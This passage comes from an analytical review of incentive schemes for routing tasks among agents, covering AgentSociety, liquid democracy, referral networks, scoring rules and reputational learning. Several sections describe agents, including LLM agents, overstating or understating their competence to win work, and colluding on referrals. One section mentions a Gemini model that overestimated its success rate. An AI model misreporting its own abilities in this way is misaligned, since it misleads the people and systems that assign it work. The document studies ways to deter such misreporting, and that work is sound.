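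But the owner could do the same with a simple table that lists the model with the best training score in each subject. Each question would go to the model listed for its subject, without votes, signals or payments. Kesari and Kesari don't report how well this would work. Their comparison with the best single model shows that routing is useful, and their comparison with the best possible routing shows that AgentSociety loses little by doing without a central dispatcher, but neither shows that the incentives improved anything.

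Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The SWE-bench scores are consistent with a test set of 252 tasks. If that is the size, the network of stronger models solved eight more tasks than the best single model. Kesari and Kesari give no margins of error.

The tests on requests with several tasks used 30 agents. AgentSociety's lead over the best single model grew from 3.3 percentage points with two tasks to 7.1 with four, mostly because the single model's score fell from 65.7 to 62.9 per cent. AgentSociety's own score rose only from 69.0 to 70.0 per cent.

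A programmed rule chose the signals in these longer requests, as in the 17-agent simulations. Kesari and Kesari don't state what chose the signals in the single-task tests in the table. So there is no evidence that the language models the agents stood for decided what to tell their neighbours.

The results also depend on how well the agents' competence is known. When Kesari and Kesari used 10 per cent of the Open LLM Leaderboard questions for training instead of 30, the advantage fell from 8.3 points to 4.6. They also had to use weaker models, because frontier models ranked almost identically across the datasets, and routing questions to other models gains nothing if one model is best at everything.

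### Four versions of the signalling rule

The paper gives inconsistent versions of the strategy it recommends. On the three-agent line, with competences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, these versions produce the following signals.

| Part of the paper | What the sender tells the receiver | The 0.6 agent's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium theorem | The lower of the two agents' reports to the ledger | 0.50 |
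| Discussion of strategy | Slightly more than the receiver's report | 0.51 |
| Lemma on best responses | Slightly more than the receiver last told the sender, up to the highest figure the sender knows | 0.51, if it last heard 0.50 |
| Pseudocode | The sender's own competence, or slightly more after a low payment | 0.60 or 0.61 |

The pseudocode would make the 0.6 agent give away its whole reward, which is probably a mistake, since the comment beside that line refers to keeping the current level of signalling. The difference between the theorem and the lemma is more important. To follow the theorem, an agent has to know what its neighbour reported to the ledger, but under the rules it sees only its own payment and the signals it receives. That information is enough to follow the lemma, and the 17-agent simulations used the lemma's version.

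The reversed sign in the payment formula also reverses the incentive. As printed, the formula would charge the middle agent 0.51 for delegating correctly to the 0.6 agent and reward it for delegating to a weaker one.

### What the ledger would have to know

Even with the sign corrected, the payment rule needs information that the ledger may not have. If the agent with competence 0.6 could report 1.0 without being caught, it would earn 1.0 − 0.51 = 0.49 instead of 0.09. In the instructions for language models, the ledger prevents this by comparing the guru's report with its true competence. But Kesari and Kesari state that agents never reveal their true competence to the ledger.

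The simulation avoids this problem because the program sets every agent's competence. A real ledger would have to estimate competence from results. After 100 tasks, the success rate of an agent with a competence of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so it takes roughly that many tasks to distinguish it from an agent with a competence of 0.6. A new agent could therefore overstate its competence to the ledger for some time.

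The ledger has a similar problem with the cap on intermediaries, which must not report more than a neighbour has told them. It receives each agent's vote, report and list of neighbours, but not the signals. If the middle agent reports 0.59, the ledger doesn't show whether that agent heard 0.59 from the 0.6 agent or heard 0.51 and guessed the higher figure. The reports are therefore not enough to check the cap, although Kesari and Kesari hold that they are.

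If the ledger can't enforce the cap, a neighbour that has watched the 0.6 agent work can take almost the whole reward. The ledger could collect the logs in which agents record their neighbours' signals, but it would need a way to stop agents from altering those logs.

### Who pays for a false claim

The fine for a false claim falls on the critical agent that believed it, not on the sender. If the receiver isn't critical, there may be no fine.

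Suppose agent A has a competence of 0.9 and agent B has a competence of 0.5. Both are linked to the same ten agents, each with a competence of 0.3 and one vote. A tells the ten its true competence, but B claims 0.95. All ten delegate their votes to B, which keeps its own vote, wins with 11 votes and truthfully reports 0.5 to the ledger.

None of the ten is critical, because none could have won with a single vote. The ledger therefore has no earlier report to subtract, and the 0.5 agent receives 0.5 plus the base fee. The fine for delegating to a weaker agent applies only to critical agents, so nobody pays it. The 0.9 agent loses the job and the user gets worse work.

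The proof of the equilibrium has a gap. Kesari and Kesari argue that an agent can't change the winner by changing what it tells agents that aren't critical. That may hold if it misleads only one such agent, but in this example the liar changes the winner by persuading ten.

The 0.9 agent could respond by claiming 0.96, and the two could keep raising their claims until both reached 1.0. Their signals would then be as uninformative as the identical boasts of agents A and B in the opening example. The ten receivers would also have little chance to learn from experience, because they earn nothing whichever agent they choose and the rules don't provide any information about how well the winner did the work. To discourage false claims, AgentSociety would have to show receivers the results or fine the agents that make them.

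### Whether the most votes go to the best agent

Even if every signal is honest, the agent with the most votes may not be the most competent, because an agent's total also depends on how many others it can reach. One agent in the 14-agent network has no link to anyone else who can do its task, so it could never receive a second vote, even with a competence of 1. Kesari and Kesari acknowledge that their system can miss a good agent inside a closed group.

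Research on liquid democracy has mostly examined a different problem, in which a group votes on a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. Here delegation can make the group less accurate even if every delegated vote goes to a more competent person. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, give the example of a star-shaped network. The voter at the centre is right 80 per cent of the time, and each of the others two-thirds of the time. If all the others delegate to the centre, the group is also right 80 per cent of the time. If the centre and 100 outer voters each cast their own vote, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because the voters' errors are independent and mostly cancel out.

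Kahng and colleagues asked whether a cleverer rule could avoid this. They considered local rules, under which a voter knows only who its neighbours are and which of them are clearly more competent than itself. They proved that any local rule that sometimes improves on direct voting will also do noticeably worse in some large groups.

The proof starts with a rule that sometimes tells a voter to delegate, since a rule that never does so can't help. Suppose it tells a voter to delegate when, say, three of the voter's ten neighbours are more competent. One can then build a large network in which a great many voters are in this position and share the same three expert neighbours. One adds enough independent voters to make direct voting reliable, but too few to outweigh the experts once the experts hold the delegated votes. If each expert is right with probability 0.75, all three are wrong about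 1.6 per cent of the time, and the group is then wrong too. This risk doesn't shrink as the group grows. Each voter's decision looks sensible given what that voter can see, but no voter can see how many others are making the same decision.

A central planner can see this, and Kahng and colleagues show that limiting how many votes one person can hold solves the problem, provided nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong. The limit must grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters, so it is very strict in large groups.

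How strongly this result applies to AgentSociety depends on the task. Only one agent can make a flight booking, so there are no other answers to combine, but several models can answer the same multiple-choice question. If their errors are independent enough, a majority vote could beat the best of them, though Kesari and Kesari didn't test this. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) proposes combining a language model's answers by delegation, letting groups of answers split their votes among several similar groups.

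### When delegation does improve a majority vote

Delegation can work without a central planner if people don't all choose the same few experts. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which delegation does no harm in large groups. The largest share of votes any one person holds must shrink towards zero as the group grows, and delegation must raise the average competence behind each vote by at least a fixed amount. For a large gain, delegation must also lift that average from below one half to above it. If it rises from 0.48 to 0.55, for example, a large group goes from almost always wrong to almost always right.

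They proved that three patterns of delegation meet these conditions, as long as competence varies continuously across the population.

| Pattern | Who delegates | Whom they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability, below 1 | Any more competent voter, at random |
| Confidence-based | Less competent voters more often | Anyone, at random |
| General continuous | Everyone with the same probability, below 1 | Anyone, but more competent voters more often |

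In the confidence-based pattern, choosing a delegate at random can help because weak voters are more likely to give up their votes. Those who still vote are therefore better than average.

These results assume that anyone can delegate to anyone. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive results to some networks in which people can delegate only to neighbours, such as random networks where everyone has the same number of links. Delegation works best in networks where no voter has vastly more links than the rest.

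AgentSociety's equilibrium is quite different from these patterns. Every agent that hears of someone better delegates to the agent with the highest signal, so in a connected community one agent can end up with all the votes. This concentration is useful for choosing who should do a job, but it harms a majority vote.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Berinsky and colleagues asked 168 people, in six groups whose members knew one another, to answer questions on various topics or delegate a whole topic to someone in their group. Participants delegated 47 per cent of the time. Less competent people delegated more often, and more competent people were more likely to be chosen. Delegation improved accuracy overall, and only one of 32 cases showed a worrying concentration of votes. But participants earned nothing for attracting votes, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate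 or hide their knowledge.

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy*, found that letting people delegate their votes made groups less accurate than simple majority voting. In one version of their laboratory experiment, groups of 15 included three experts, whose information was right 70 per cent of the time. The others' accuracy was between 50 and 70 per cent, and each person knew their own accuracy and the experts'. In equilibrium, only people below about 53 per cent should delegate, because each delegated vote removes an independent opinion. Across the experiment, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have.

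A second experiment replaced the exact figures with a visual task in which participants judged the direction of moving dots. They estimated their own accuracy correctly but overestimated the experts', and delegation again did worse than majority voting. The first experiment is more informative here because people relied on the experts too much even though the competence signals were completely accurate.

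### When using one's competence takes effort

Agents may also delegate to save effort. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2018) models this as a game. An agent that votes directly gets a payoff equal to its own accuracy minus the effort it spends, while an agent that delegates gets the accuracy of whoever finally casts its vote and spends no effort. If the delegations form a circle, nobody casts the vote and its accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

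This can leave a group relying on a poor expert. Suppose one agent can vote with an accuracy of 0.52 without effort. The others would always be right, but only with effort that lowers their payoff by 0.49. Each of them gets 0.51 by voting and 0.52 by delegating to the first agent, so they all delegate. If one of them made the effort, the rest could delegate to that agent and have an accuracy of 1. But that agent would get 0.01 less than it does by delegating, so none of them makes the effort.

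Bloembergen and colleagues also simulated networks of 250 agents that could see their neighbours' accuracy. When agents took turns revising their choices, they settled on a single guru whose accuracy was within 1 per cent of the best available. When all agents chose once, at the same time, even a small average effort penalty of 0.025 left up to half of them delegating in circles.

AgentSociety lets agents revise their votes with each request, which should help them avoid such circles. It also pays the winner a base fee to cover the cost of the work, but the fee would have to reflect what the work costs that agent. The 0.6 agent on the three-agent line earns only 0.09 on top of the fee. If its costs exceed the fee by more than that, it does better to hide its competence and let the 0.5 agent do the job.

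## Referral networks: experts who advertise their skills to colleagues

In a referral network, experts (people or programs) pass problems they can't solve to colleagues, much as a family doctor sends a patient to a specialist. Unlike AgentSociety, a referral network has no ledger that counts votes or sets fines, so each expert has to learn for itself which colleagues are good at which topics. That takes many referrals, and some of them go to the wrong colleague. *Proactive Skill Posting in Referral Networks* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2016) shortens the process by letting experts advertise their best skills.

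Each expert earns a fee for the work it attracts, so it wants as many referrals as possible. It loses nothing when a colleague learns its true competence, so it lacks the motive that agents in AgentSociety have for understating. One would expect experts to overstate, so KhudaBukhsh and his colleagues added a penalty to stop them. They later found that an expert could exploit the penalty by understating its skill.

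The simulations used 1,000 networks, each with 100 experts and 10 topics. About 3 per cent of experts have specialist training in any given topic. Each problem goes first to a random expert. An expert who cannot solve the problem refers it to one neighbour, and if the neighbour fails too, the problem stays unsolved.

A good referral makes a large difference. Suppose the first expert has a competence of 0.2 on the topic and refers its failures to a colleague. If the colleague is no better, the two solve 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36 per cent of problems. If the colleague has a competence of 0.8, they solve 84 per cent.

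Before the first problem arrives, each expert tells its neighbours its two best topics and its competence in both. It does this only once and gives no figures for the other eight topics. From then on, each neighbour learns only from the results of its own referrals, so an expert that disappoints one neighbour keeps its reputation with the others.

### How a neighbour decides whom to ask

A neighbour keeps a list of results for each colleague on each topic, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It refers the next problem to the colleague with the highest score, which is

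m + s / √n

where m is the average of the list, s is its standard deviation (a measure of how much the entries vary) and n is the number of entries. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large when a colleague has a short and mixed record, and it shrinks as the record grows. Rules of this kind are called upper-confidence rules, because they rank each option by roughly the best value it could plausibly have.

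Without advertisements, every list starts with one 0 and one 1, which gives every colleague a score of 1. The neighbour then has to try its colleagues to tell them apart. With advertisements, a list starts with two entries equal to the claimed competence. A colleague that claims 0.8 scores 0.8, with no bonus because its two entries are identical, and gets the first problem ahead of one that claims 0.6.

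If it solves that problem, its score rises to 0.93. If it fails, its score stays at 0.8, because the average falls to 0.53 but the bonus rises to 0.27. A second failure brings the score down to 0.63. The claim matters less as results accumulate, and after 100 referrals it accounts for only 2 of 102 entries.

For a topic that the colleague didn't advertise, the neighbour starts with two entries equal to the colleague's second-best skill, the most favourable figure that fits the advertisement. Grossman's buyers, by contrast, took silence to mean the worst. Optimism makes sense here because a neighbour that overestimates a colleague will refer problems to it, see it fail and lower the estimate, while one that underestimates a colleague may never refer anything to it and so never discover the mistake.

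In the simulations with honest experts, advertising helped most at the start, when networks that used it solved far more problems. These networks also reached their best performance sooner.

### The first penalty and how understating could beat it

An expert gains only temporarily by overstating its competence, because results soon outweigh the claim, but it can still take early referrals from better colleagues. The first penalty was meant to prevent this. When an expert fails on a topic it advertised, the neighbour records −0.35 instead of 0 with a probability equal to the competence the expert claimed. On average, an expert that claimed 0.9 incurs the penalty on nine failures in ten, and one that claimed 0.5 incurs it on half.

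Suppose an expert has competence c and claims a. In the long run, its average entry is

c − 0.35 × a × (1 − c)

The penalty rises with the level of skill an expert claims, regardless of how accurate the claim is, so an expert always gets a better average by understating their skill than by reporting it honestly.

A year later, in *Incentive Compatible Proactive Skill Posting in Referral Networks*, KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen illustrated the flaw with two equally able experts. If both have a competence of 0.8, for example, the honest one claims 0.8 and averages 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.744. The other claims 0.6 and averages 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.758. A neighbour that compares the two averages will send its problems to the expert that understated its competence.

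However, the comparison assumes that the neighbour has already tried both experts many times. At the start, the honest expert has a score of 0.8 and the understating expert has 0.6. The lower score can't change until the neighbour refers something to that expert, and the neighbour has no reason to do so while the honest expert's score is settling near 0.744. The neighbour will try the understating expert only if the honest one has a run of bad luck. This probably explains why understating did not benefit experts in the simulations, even under the first penalty.

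### The second penalty

The second penalty depends on the gap between what an expert claimed and what the neighbour has observed. The neighbour subtracts it from every result, whether the expert succeeds or fails:

penalty = C × ( |a₁ − m₁| × n₁/(n₁ + 50) + |a₂ − m₂| × n₂/(n₂ + 50) )

Here a₁ and a₂ are the expert's claims about its best and second-best topics, m₁ and m₂ are its observed success rates on those topics, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results used to calculate those rates. C sets the size of the penalty and is 1 for the upper-confidence rule.

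The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, so the formula penalizes understating as much as overstating. In the example with two experts, the honest one now averages 0.8 in the long run. The other has claimed 0.6 on both its advertised topics, so it loses 0.2 + 0.2 on every result and averages 0.4. The formula doesn't include the topic of the current problem, so a lie about one topic lowers an expert's standing on all ten.

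The fraction n/(n + 50) phases in the penalty as n, the number of results on a topic, grows. After 5 results, only 9 per cent of the gap counts, and after 50 results, half of it does. This protects honest experts that are unlucky at first, but it also means a liar receives only a small penalty if the relationship is short.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues sketch a proof that an expert does not benefit from lying in the long run if everyone else is honest. As the number of results grows, the observed success rates approach the expert's true competence and the fractions approach 1, so an honest expert's penalty shrinks to zero. A liar's penalty stays above some positive amount because at least one of its claims remains wrong. The bonus for uncertainty disappears for both, since s is bounded and √n keeps growing. The neighbour eventually ranks experts by their average results minus penalties, and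 an expert scores higher on this measure if it was honest.

The proof assumes that the neighbour tries every expert infinitely often. Two other learning rules in the paper, ε-greedy and Q-learning, meet this condition by occasionally referring a problem to a random colleague. ε-greedy otherwise picks the colleague with the best average, while Q-learning adjusts an estimate of each colleague's value after every result. The upper-confidence rule makes no random referrals, so a neighbour can drop an expert after a few early failures and never learn that it was honest and able. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues point out that a few random referrals would fix this.

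A result about the limit also doesn't show how much an agent can gain by lying before then. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) bounds this gain for a related problem, in which a single chooser repeatedly picks among agents that describe themselves. The chooser uses a grim trigger, permanently dropping any agent whose results fall too far short of its descriptions. Over T rounds, an agent that lies can take at most on the order of √T selections from an honest rival. If the relationship lasts 100 times as long, this bound grows only about tenfold. But the theorem assumes that agents never describe themselves as worse than they are, so it doesn't cover understating.

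### What lying earned in the simulations

To measure the gain from lying, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues picked one expert in each of the 1,000 networks and ran the simulation twice. The expert was honest in one run and lied in the other, while everyone else was honest in both. The table shows the total referrals these experts received when honest, divided by the total when they lied. A figure above 1 means honesty brought more referrals.

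| Best topic | Second-best topic | Upper-confidence rule, first penalty | Upper-confidence rule, second penalty | Q-learning, second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Overstated | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Overstated | Honest | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Overstated | Overstated | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Honest | Understated | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Understated | Honest | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Understated | Understated | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.56 |
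| Understated | Overstated | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Overstated | Understated | 1.04 | 1.50 | 1.63 |

Under the first penalty, overstating made almost no difference, and an expert that overstated both skills got about 3 per cent more referrals than an honest one. Under the second penalty, the same lie lost the expert a fifth of its referrals. The largest ratio of referrals when honest to referrals when lying was 1.63, which means that the expert kept only 61 per cent of the referrals it would have had by being honest. Under ε-greedy, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.12 with the first penalty and from 1.03 to 1.36 with the second.

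Under the second penalty with Q-learning, an expert could still get about 3 per cent more referrals by being honest about its best topic and overstating its skill in its second-best. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues attribute this to the way neighbours treat unadvertised topics. The claim about the second-best topic also sets the starting estimate for the other eight, so overstating it makes the expert look better on nine topics, while only referrals on one of them provide evidence against the claim. When the researchers doubled the length of the simulation, the ratio of an honest expert's referrals to a lying one's rose from 0.97 to 1.04, so the lie no longer helped.

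These figures probably understate the rewards of lying. They exclude each expert's first 1,000 referrals, when an inflated claim is most useful. They are also totals over many networks, so some experts may have gained from a lie that hurt the liar on average.

The simulations also don't show what happens when several experts lie. In his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Learning in Referral Networks*, KhudaBukhsh (2017) lists this as an open problem, because honesty might stop being a best response once others are dishonest. He also raises the possibility of collusion, in which two experts send each other problems that a third could solve better. On 42 per cent of links in his simulations, one expert made at least 80 per cent of the referrals. If referrals bring in money, an expert that gets few in return might have a reason to collude.

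### Honest mistakes

The second penalty treats an expert that misjudges its own competence the same as one that lies, because both make the same false claim. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off, since a rule that is harsher on lies is also harsher on mistakes.

They tested it by adding random errors to honest claims, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1. Under the first penalty, the smaller errors did no lasting harm, and even with the larger ones the network did better than it did without advertisements. The larger errors did more harm under the second penalty. With the upper-confidence rule, they eliminated the long-run benefit of advertising, although the early benefit remained. With Q-learning, they made the network do worse than it did without advertisements.

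The size of the penalty helps to explain the difference. C was 1 for the upper-confidence rule but 3 for Q-learning. When errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical error is about 0.08. An honest expert off by this much on both topics eventually loses 0.16 per result with the upper-confidence rule and 0.48 with Q-learning. But size can't be the whole explanation, because ε-greedy used a C of 2 and tolerated the errors best. It solved about 77 per cent of problems with either level of error and 75 per cent without advertisements.

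Larger errors would do more damage. The Gemini model that overestimated its success rate by 55 percentage points would eventually lose at least 0.55 per result, which would bring its average below zero. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of risks in companies' systems of AI agents, lists misrouted tasks and gamed capability signals as separate risks. A penalty based only on the gap between estimated and actual success rates doesn't show which has occurred.

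As KhudaBukhsh notes in his thesis, experts that improve face a similar problem because they advertise only once. Suppose an expert honestly claims 0.6 on its best topic and practice later raises its competence to 0.8. Once the neighbour's records reflect this, the expert loses 0.2 per result and averages 0.6, the same as before. If C were 2, it would average 0.4 and look worse. KhudaBukhsh suggests letting experts send occasional updates, but he doesn't test this.

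KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also tried the method on real programs, whose skills don't follow a neat statistical distribution. They used 100 solvers for the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether an assignment of true or false to each variable in a logical formula can make the formula true. Six families of formulas served as topics, and a solver succeeded if it found such an assignment within one second. Advertising helped only early on with the upper-confidence rule, but gave a modest lead throughout with ε-greedy. The experiment shows that advertising can be useful for real solvers, but it doesn't test whether the penalty deters lying, because the programs did not choose what to claim.

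### Advertising what others lack

The topics an expert is best at may not be the ones its neighbours most need to hear about. In *Market-aware Proactive Skill Posting* (2018), KhudaBukhsh, Hong and Carbonell give the example of a brain surgeon who may diagnose colds more reliably than she operates on brains, but every other doctor can diagnose colds reliably too. They therefore had each expert advertise the two topics on which it was furthest above the network's average.

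| Topic | Network average | The expert's competence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

Under the new rule, the expert advertises topics 1 and 5 instead of topics 3 and 4, on which it is worse than average. Neighbours again make the most favourable assumption about the other topics, which is now that the expert's advantage on them is as large as on topic 5. For example, their initial estimate of its competence on topic 3 is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, although its actual competence there is 0.7.

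The networks solved more problems in the early phase than under the original rule, and the gain was larger when some topics were much harder than others. With the second penalty, honesty also did at least as well as every lie that KhudaBukhsh and colleagues tried, with ratios from 1.0006 to 1.80. The ratios were again closest to 1 when experts overstated their skill only in the second-best of their advertised topics.

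The method requires every expert to know the network's average competence on every topic. In a real network, someone would have to estimate those averages, perhaps from the experts' own claims. An expert could then make itself look unusual by exaggerating its own skill and by shifting the average.

### Scoring rules: paying for accurate forecasts

The penalties above work only when the record is long enough for a lie to be detected. A scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, can make honesty the best response even for a single forecast. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster that gives an event probability q receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

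Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of snow is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it reports 0.9, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. In general, a report lowers the expected score by the square of its difference from the forecaster's belief, so the forecaster does best to report what it believes.

Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2012), in *Task Routing for Prediction Tasks*, extended this idea to reward good referrals too. A question such as "Will it snow next Tuesday in Boston?" passes along a chain of agents. Each one updates the probability and chooses who gets the question next. In the simplest version, agent i receives

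(1 − α) × sᵢ + α × sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ₋₁

where sᵢ is the score of agent i's forecast and α is a number between 0 and 1. The payment depends partly on how much the agent improved the forecast it received, and partly on how good the forecast was after the next agent's update. The last agent in the chain makes no referral and receives only the improvement in the score.

Suppose the starting forecast of snow is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the first agent raises the forecast to 0.7. The agent then passes the question to a colleague that raises the forecast to 0.9, and it snows. The three forecasts score 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99, so the first agent receives 0.455 + 0.495 − 0.75 = 0.20. If it had chosen a colleague with nothing to add, it would have received 0.16.

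Zhang and colleagues measure competence by how many independent clues an agent has about the event. They assume at first that each agent knows how many clues the others have, but not what those clues indicate. They prove that agents then report honestly in equilibrium. If every agent can reach every other, each also passes the question to the best-informed agent that hasn't yet seen it.

In a network with fewer links, the best choice may be a poorly informed neighbour that knows an expert. An agent could then be paid according to the forecast two steps later. But if every agent is paid this way, the first has to predict the second's choice, which depends on the third's, and so on. Zhang and colleagues solve this by alternating the payments, so that odd-numbered agents look two steps ahead and even-numbered agents only one. The first agent then needs to know only about its neighbours and their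 neighbours.

In a simulation of 100 agents with about ten links each, roughly one agent in ten had 46 clues and the rest had one. A question that moved at random would have collected at most about 55 clues in ten steps. In networks where most links were local, it collected 150 on average when agents looked one step ahead. The alternating rule raised this to 183, and a similar rule that looked up to three steps ahead raised it to 227.

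These agents don't need to advertise, because those around them already know how well informed they are. One way to elicit an expert's competence is to ask it to forecast its own success and then score the forecast. This works if the forecast has no other consequences, but it can fail if the forecast decides who gets the job. Suppose an expert with a competence of 0.6 claims 0.71 to beat a rival that claims 0.70. The lie lowers its expected score by 0.11², or about 0.012, so the expert still comes out ahead if the job brings a profit of 0.1.

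According to *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Boutilier showed in 2011 how to remove this temptation by compensating experts for their forecasts' effect on the decision. In the example, an expert that doesn't get the job would still receive 0.1, so it would have no reason to exaggerate. The compensation has to be exact, which requires knowing what the job is worth to each expert. The 2026 paper adapts the approach to language models that compete to be selected. It adds a payment that makes a lie more costly if the lie would change who is selected, so that models can still have reason to be honest despite some error in the payments, even when only a few reports are checked.

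## Repeated contact on a network: how agents learn who is competent

A neighbour in a referral network can stop sending problems to a disappointing colleague, but the link remains and the neighbour may try again later. *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2016) studies what happens when neighbours cut the link for good. In its model, agents make no claims about themselves, and neighbours judge them only by results. Learning who is competent still leaves every agent worse off on average than if nobody had learned anything.

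### When neighbours cut a link

Each agent gives every neighbour a stream of benefits and pays a fixed cost to keep each link. In this model, an agent's competence is the average benefit it gives each neighbour per day. The actual benefits vary randomly around that average. At the start, agents don't know each other's competence and need not know their own. They know only the bell curve from which each agent's competence is drawn.

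An agent's reputation is the score its neighbours expect. All of them see every benefit the agent provides, so they always agree about it. Under Bayes' rule, the reputation is a weighted average of the starting estimate and the observed results. Suppose the starting estimate is 2, and both the score and a day's benefit on one link have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent has k links and has provided b per link per day over t days, its reputation is

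(2 + k × t × b) / (1 + k × t)

Suppose also that a link costs 1 a day. Once the agent's reputation falls to 1, its neighbours no longer expect to gain from their links to it, so they all cut them. The agent then can't produce better results, so its reputation can't recover.

If the agent provides only 0.5 per link on its first day and has one link, its reputation falls to 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 and it keeps the link. With two links, its reputation falls to 3 / 3 = 1 and it loses both. Extra links bring an agent more benefits from others, but they also reveal sooner how little it provides.

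The number of links affects when an agent drops out, but not whether it ever does. Let μ be the starting reputation, σ the standard deviation of the score and c the cost of a link. The probability that the agent never drops out is

2Φ((μ − c)/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. For the agent in the example this is 68 per cent, so 32 per cent of such agents drop out. Only 16 per cent have a score below the cost of a link. Half of the agents that lose their links were therefore worth keeping, and lost them through bad luck.

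### A chain of three agents

Suppose three agents form a line. The left and middle agents start with a reputation of 2 and the right agent with 4, and everything else is as before. The right agent is almost certain to stay. There is a 46 per cent chance that both links last forever, a 22 per cent chance that only the link between the middle and right agents does, and a 32 per cent chance that both eventually disappear.

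How long a link lasts before it breaks depends on the neighbours. Suppose that, with one link, the left agent's results would bring its reputation down to 1 in one day, and the middle agent's would in four. The middle agent starts with two links, so it goes through those four days of evidence twice as fast until the left agent drops out.

| Left agent | Day the left agent drops out | Evidence the middle agent has left | Day the middle agent drops out |
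|---|---|---|---|
| Never drops out | – | – | 2 |
| Normal signals | 1 | 2 days' worth | 3 |
| Signals twice as precise | 0.5 | 3 days' worth | 3.5 |

When the left agent's signals are twice as precise, the middle agent keeps its link to the right agent for an extra half day. That link gives the middle agent about 3 a day after costs, so the extra half day adds about 1.5. The left agent loses half a day with the middle agent, but on average a middle agent that is going to drop out is worth no more than the link costs. If the middle agent were going to stay forever, the left agent would lose about 0.7. Zhang and van der Schaar conclude that more precise signals from the left agent raise total welfare if the right agent is good enough.

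### Who gains when one agent is easier to judge

The effect of more precise signals alternates along a chain. *Reputational Dynamics in Financial Networks During a Crisis* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2018) uses the same model and gives an example with four agents in a line, where the first agent's signals become more precise.

| Agent | Effect on its links | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First | If it drops out, it does so sooner | Falls |
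| Second | Loses a weak first agent sooner, then reveals less about itself and keeps its other links longer | Rises |
| Third | Stays linked to a weak second agent for longer, reveals more about itself and loses its other links sooner | Falls |
| Fourth | Loses a weak third agent sooner and keeps its other links longer | Rises |

Agents one or three links away therefore gain, and an agent two links away loses, provided they have other links to keep or lose. (Both papers formally state that an odd number of "hops" causes harm. This agrees with the example only if "hops" means the agents in between, not the links.) The pattern holds when only one path connects the agents. In a network with loops, more precise signals can hurt even a direct neighbour.

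The first agent always loses because it starts with every link it can have, so it can lose links after bad results but can't gain any after good ones. In an extension of the model, two agents can form a new link once both have a high enough reputation, and an agent can then gain from being easier to judge. The basic model therefore includes the risk of losing partners but leaves out the chance to attract new ones, which is the main reason to advertise competence.

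### Why learning lowers welfare

When a neighbour's reputation has just fallen to the cost of a link, an agent expects to gain nothing by either keeping or cutting the link. But if the agent cuts it, the neighbour loses a partner whose reputation is still above the cost, and the agent ignores this loss. Since any agent may lose a partner this way, learning reduces everyone's expected welfare.

Two linked agents that both start with a reputation of 2 each gain 1 a day on average if neither learns anything. If they learn, both remain in the long run in only 47 per cent of such pairs. These survivors are better than average, with a mean score of 2.46, so each gains 1.46 a day. The average gain per agent over all pairs is therefore 0.47 × 1.46, or 0.68 a day.

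The agents would lose less if they were not short-sighted. They cut a link as soon as they expect its benefit in the next moment to fall below its cost, even though the neighbour's true score is then as likely to be above that cost as below it. A patient agent would accept a small loss for a while to find out which, since it could keep a good neighbour for years and drop a bad one later.

Zhang and van der Schaar represent patience indirectly, by adding a subsidy for each link that makes short-sighted agents wait longer before cutting it. They prove that a large enough subsidy makes total welfare higher with learning than without it. If the subsidy is extremely large, agents almost never cut a link, and the advantage of learning disappears. The next table applies their formulas to the pair of agents, with a subsidy of 1.5 a day. The gains exclude the subsidy, because somebody has to pay for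 it.

| Starting reputation of both agents | Gain without learning | Gain with learning | Gain with learning and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

These are long-run averages per agent per day. Patience is hardly better than ignorance when both agents are probably worth keeping anyway. It helps much more when their starting reputations are close to the cost, because the agents then have more to learn about whether the link is worthwhile.

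Faster learning can also raise welfare if agents that drop out can return often enough, because weak agents leave to improve sooner. Zhang and van der Schaar show this for agents that come back after a short wait with a new score and their original reputation, as a worker might after retraining.

Another remedy is to limit exposure. If some agents have much higher reputations than the rest, the best network links those agents to everyone but leaves the weaker agents unlinked to one another. A link between two weak agents would benefit each slightly, but both might lose their links to strong ones. In the 2007–09 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve kept its Term Auction Facility loans anonymous to spare weaker banks the stigma of borrowing. Zhang and van der Schaar cite this as an example of why anonymity matters in a crisis.

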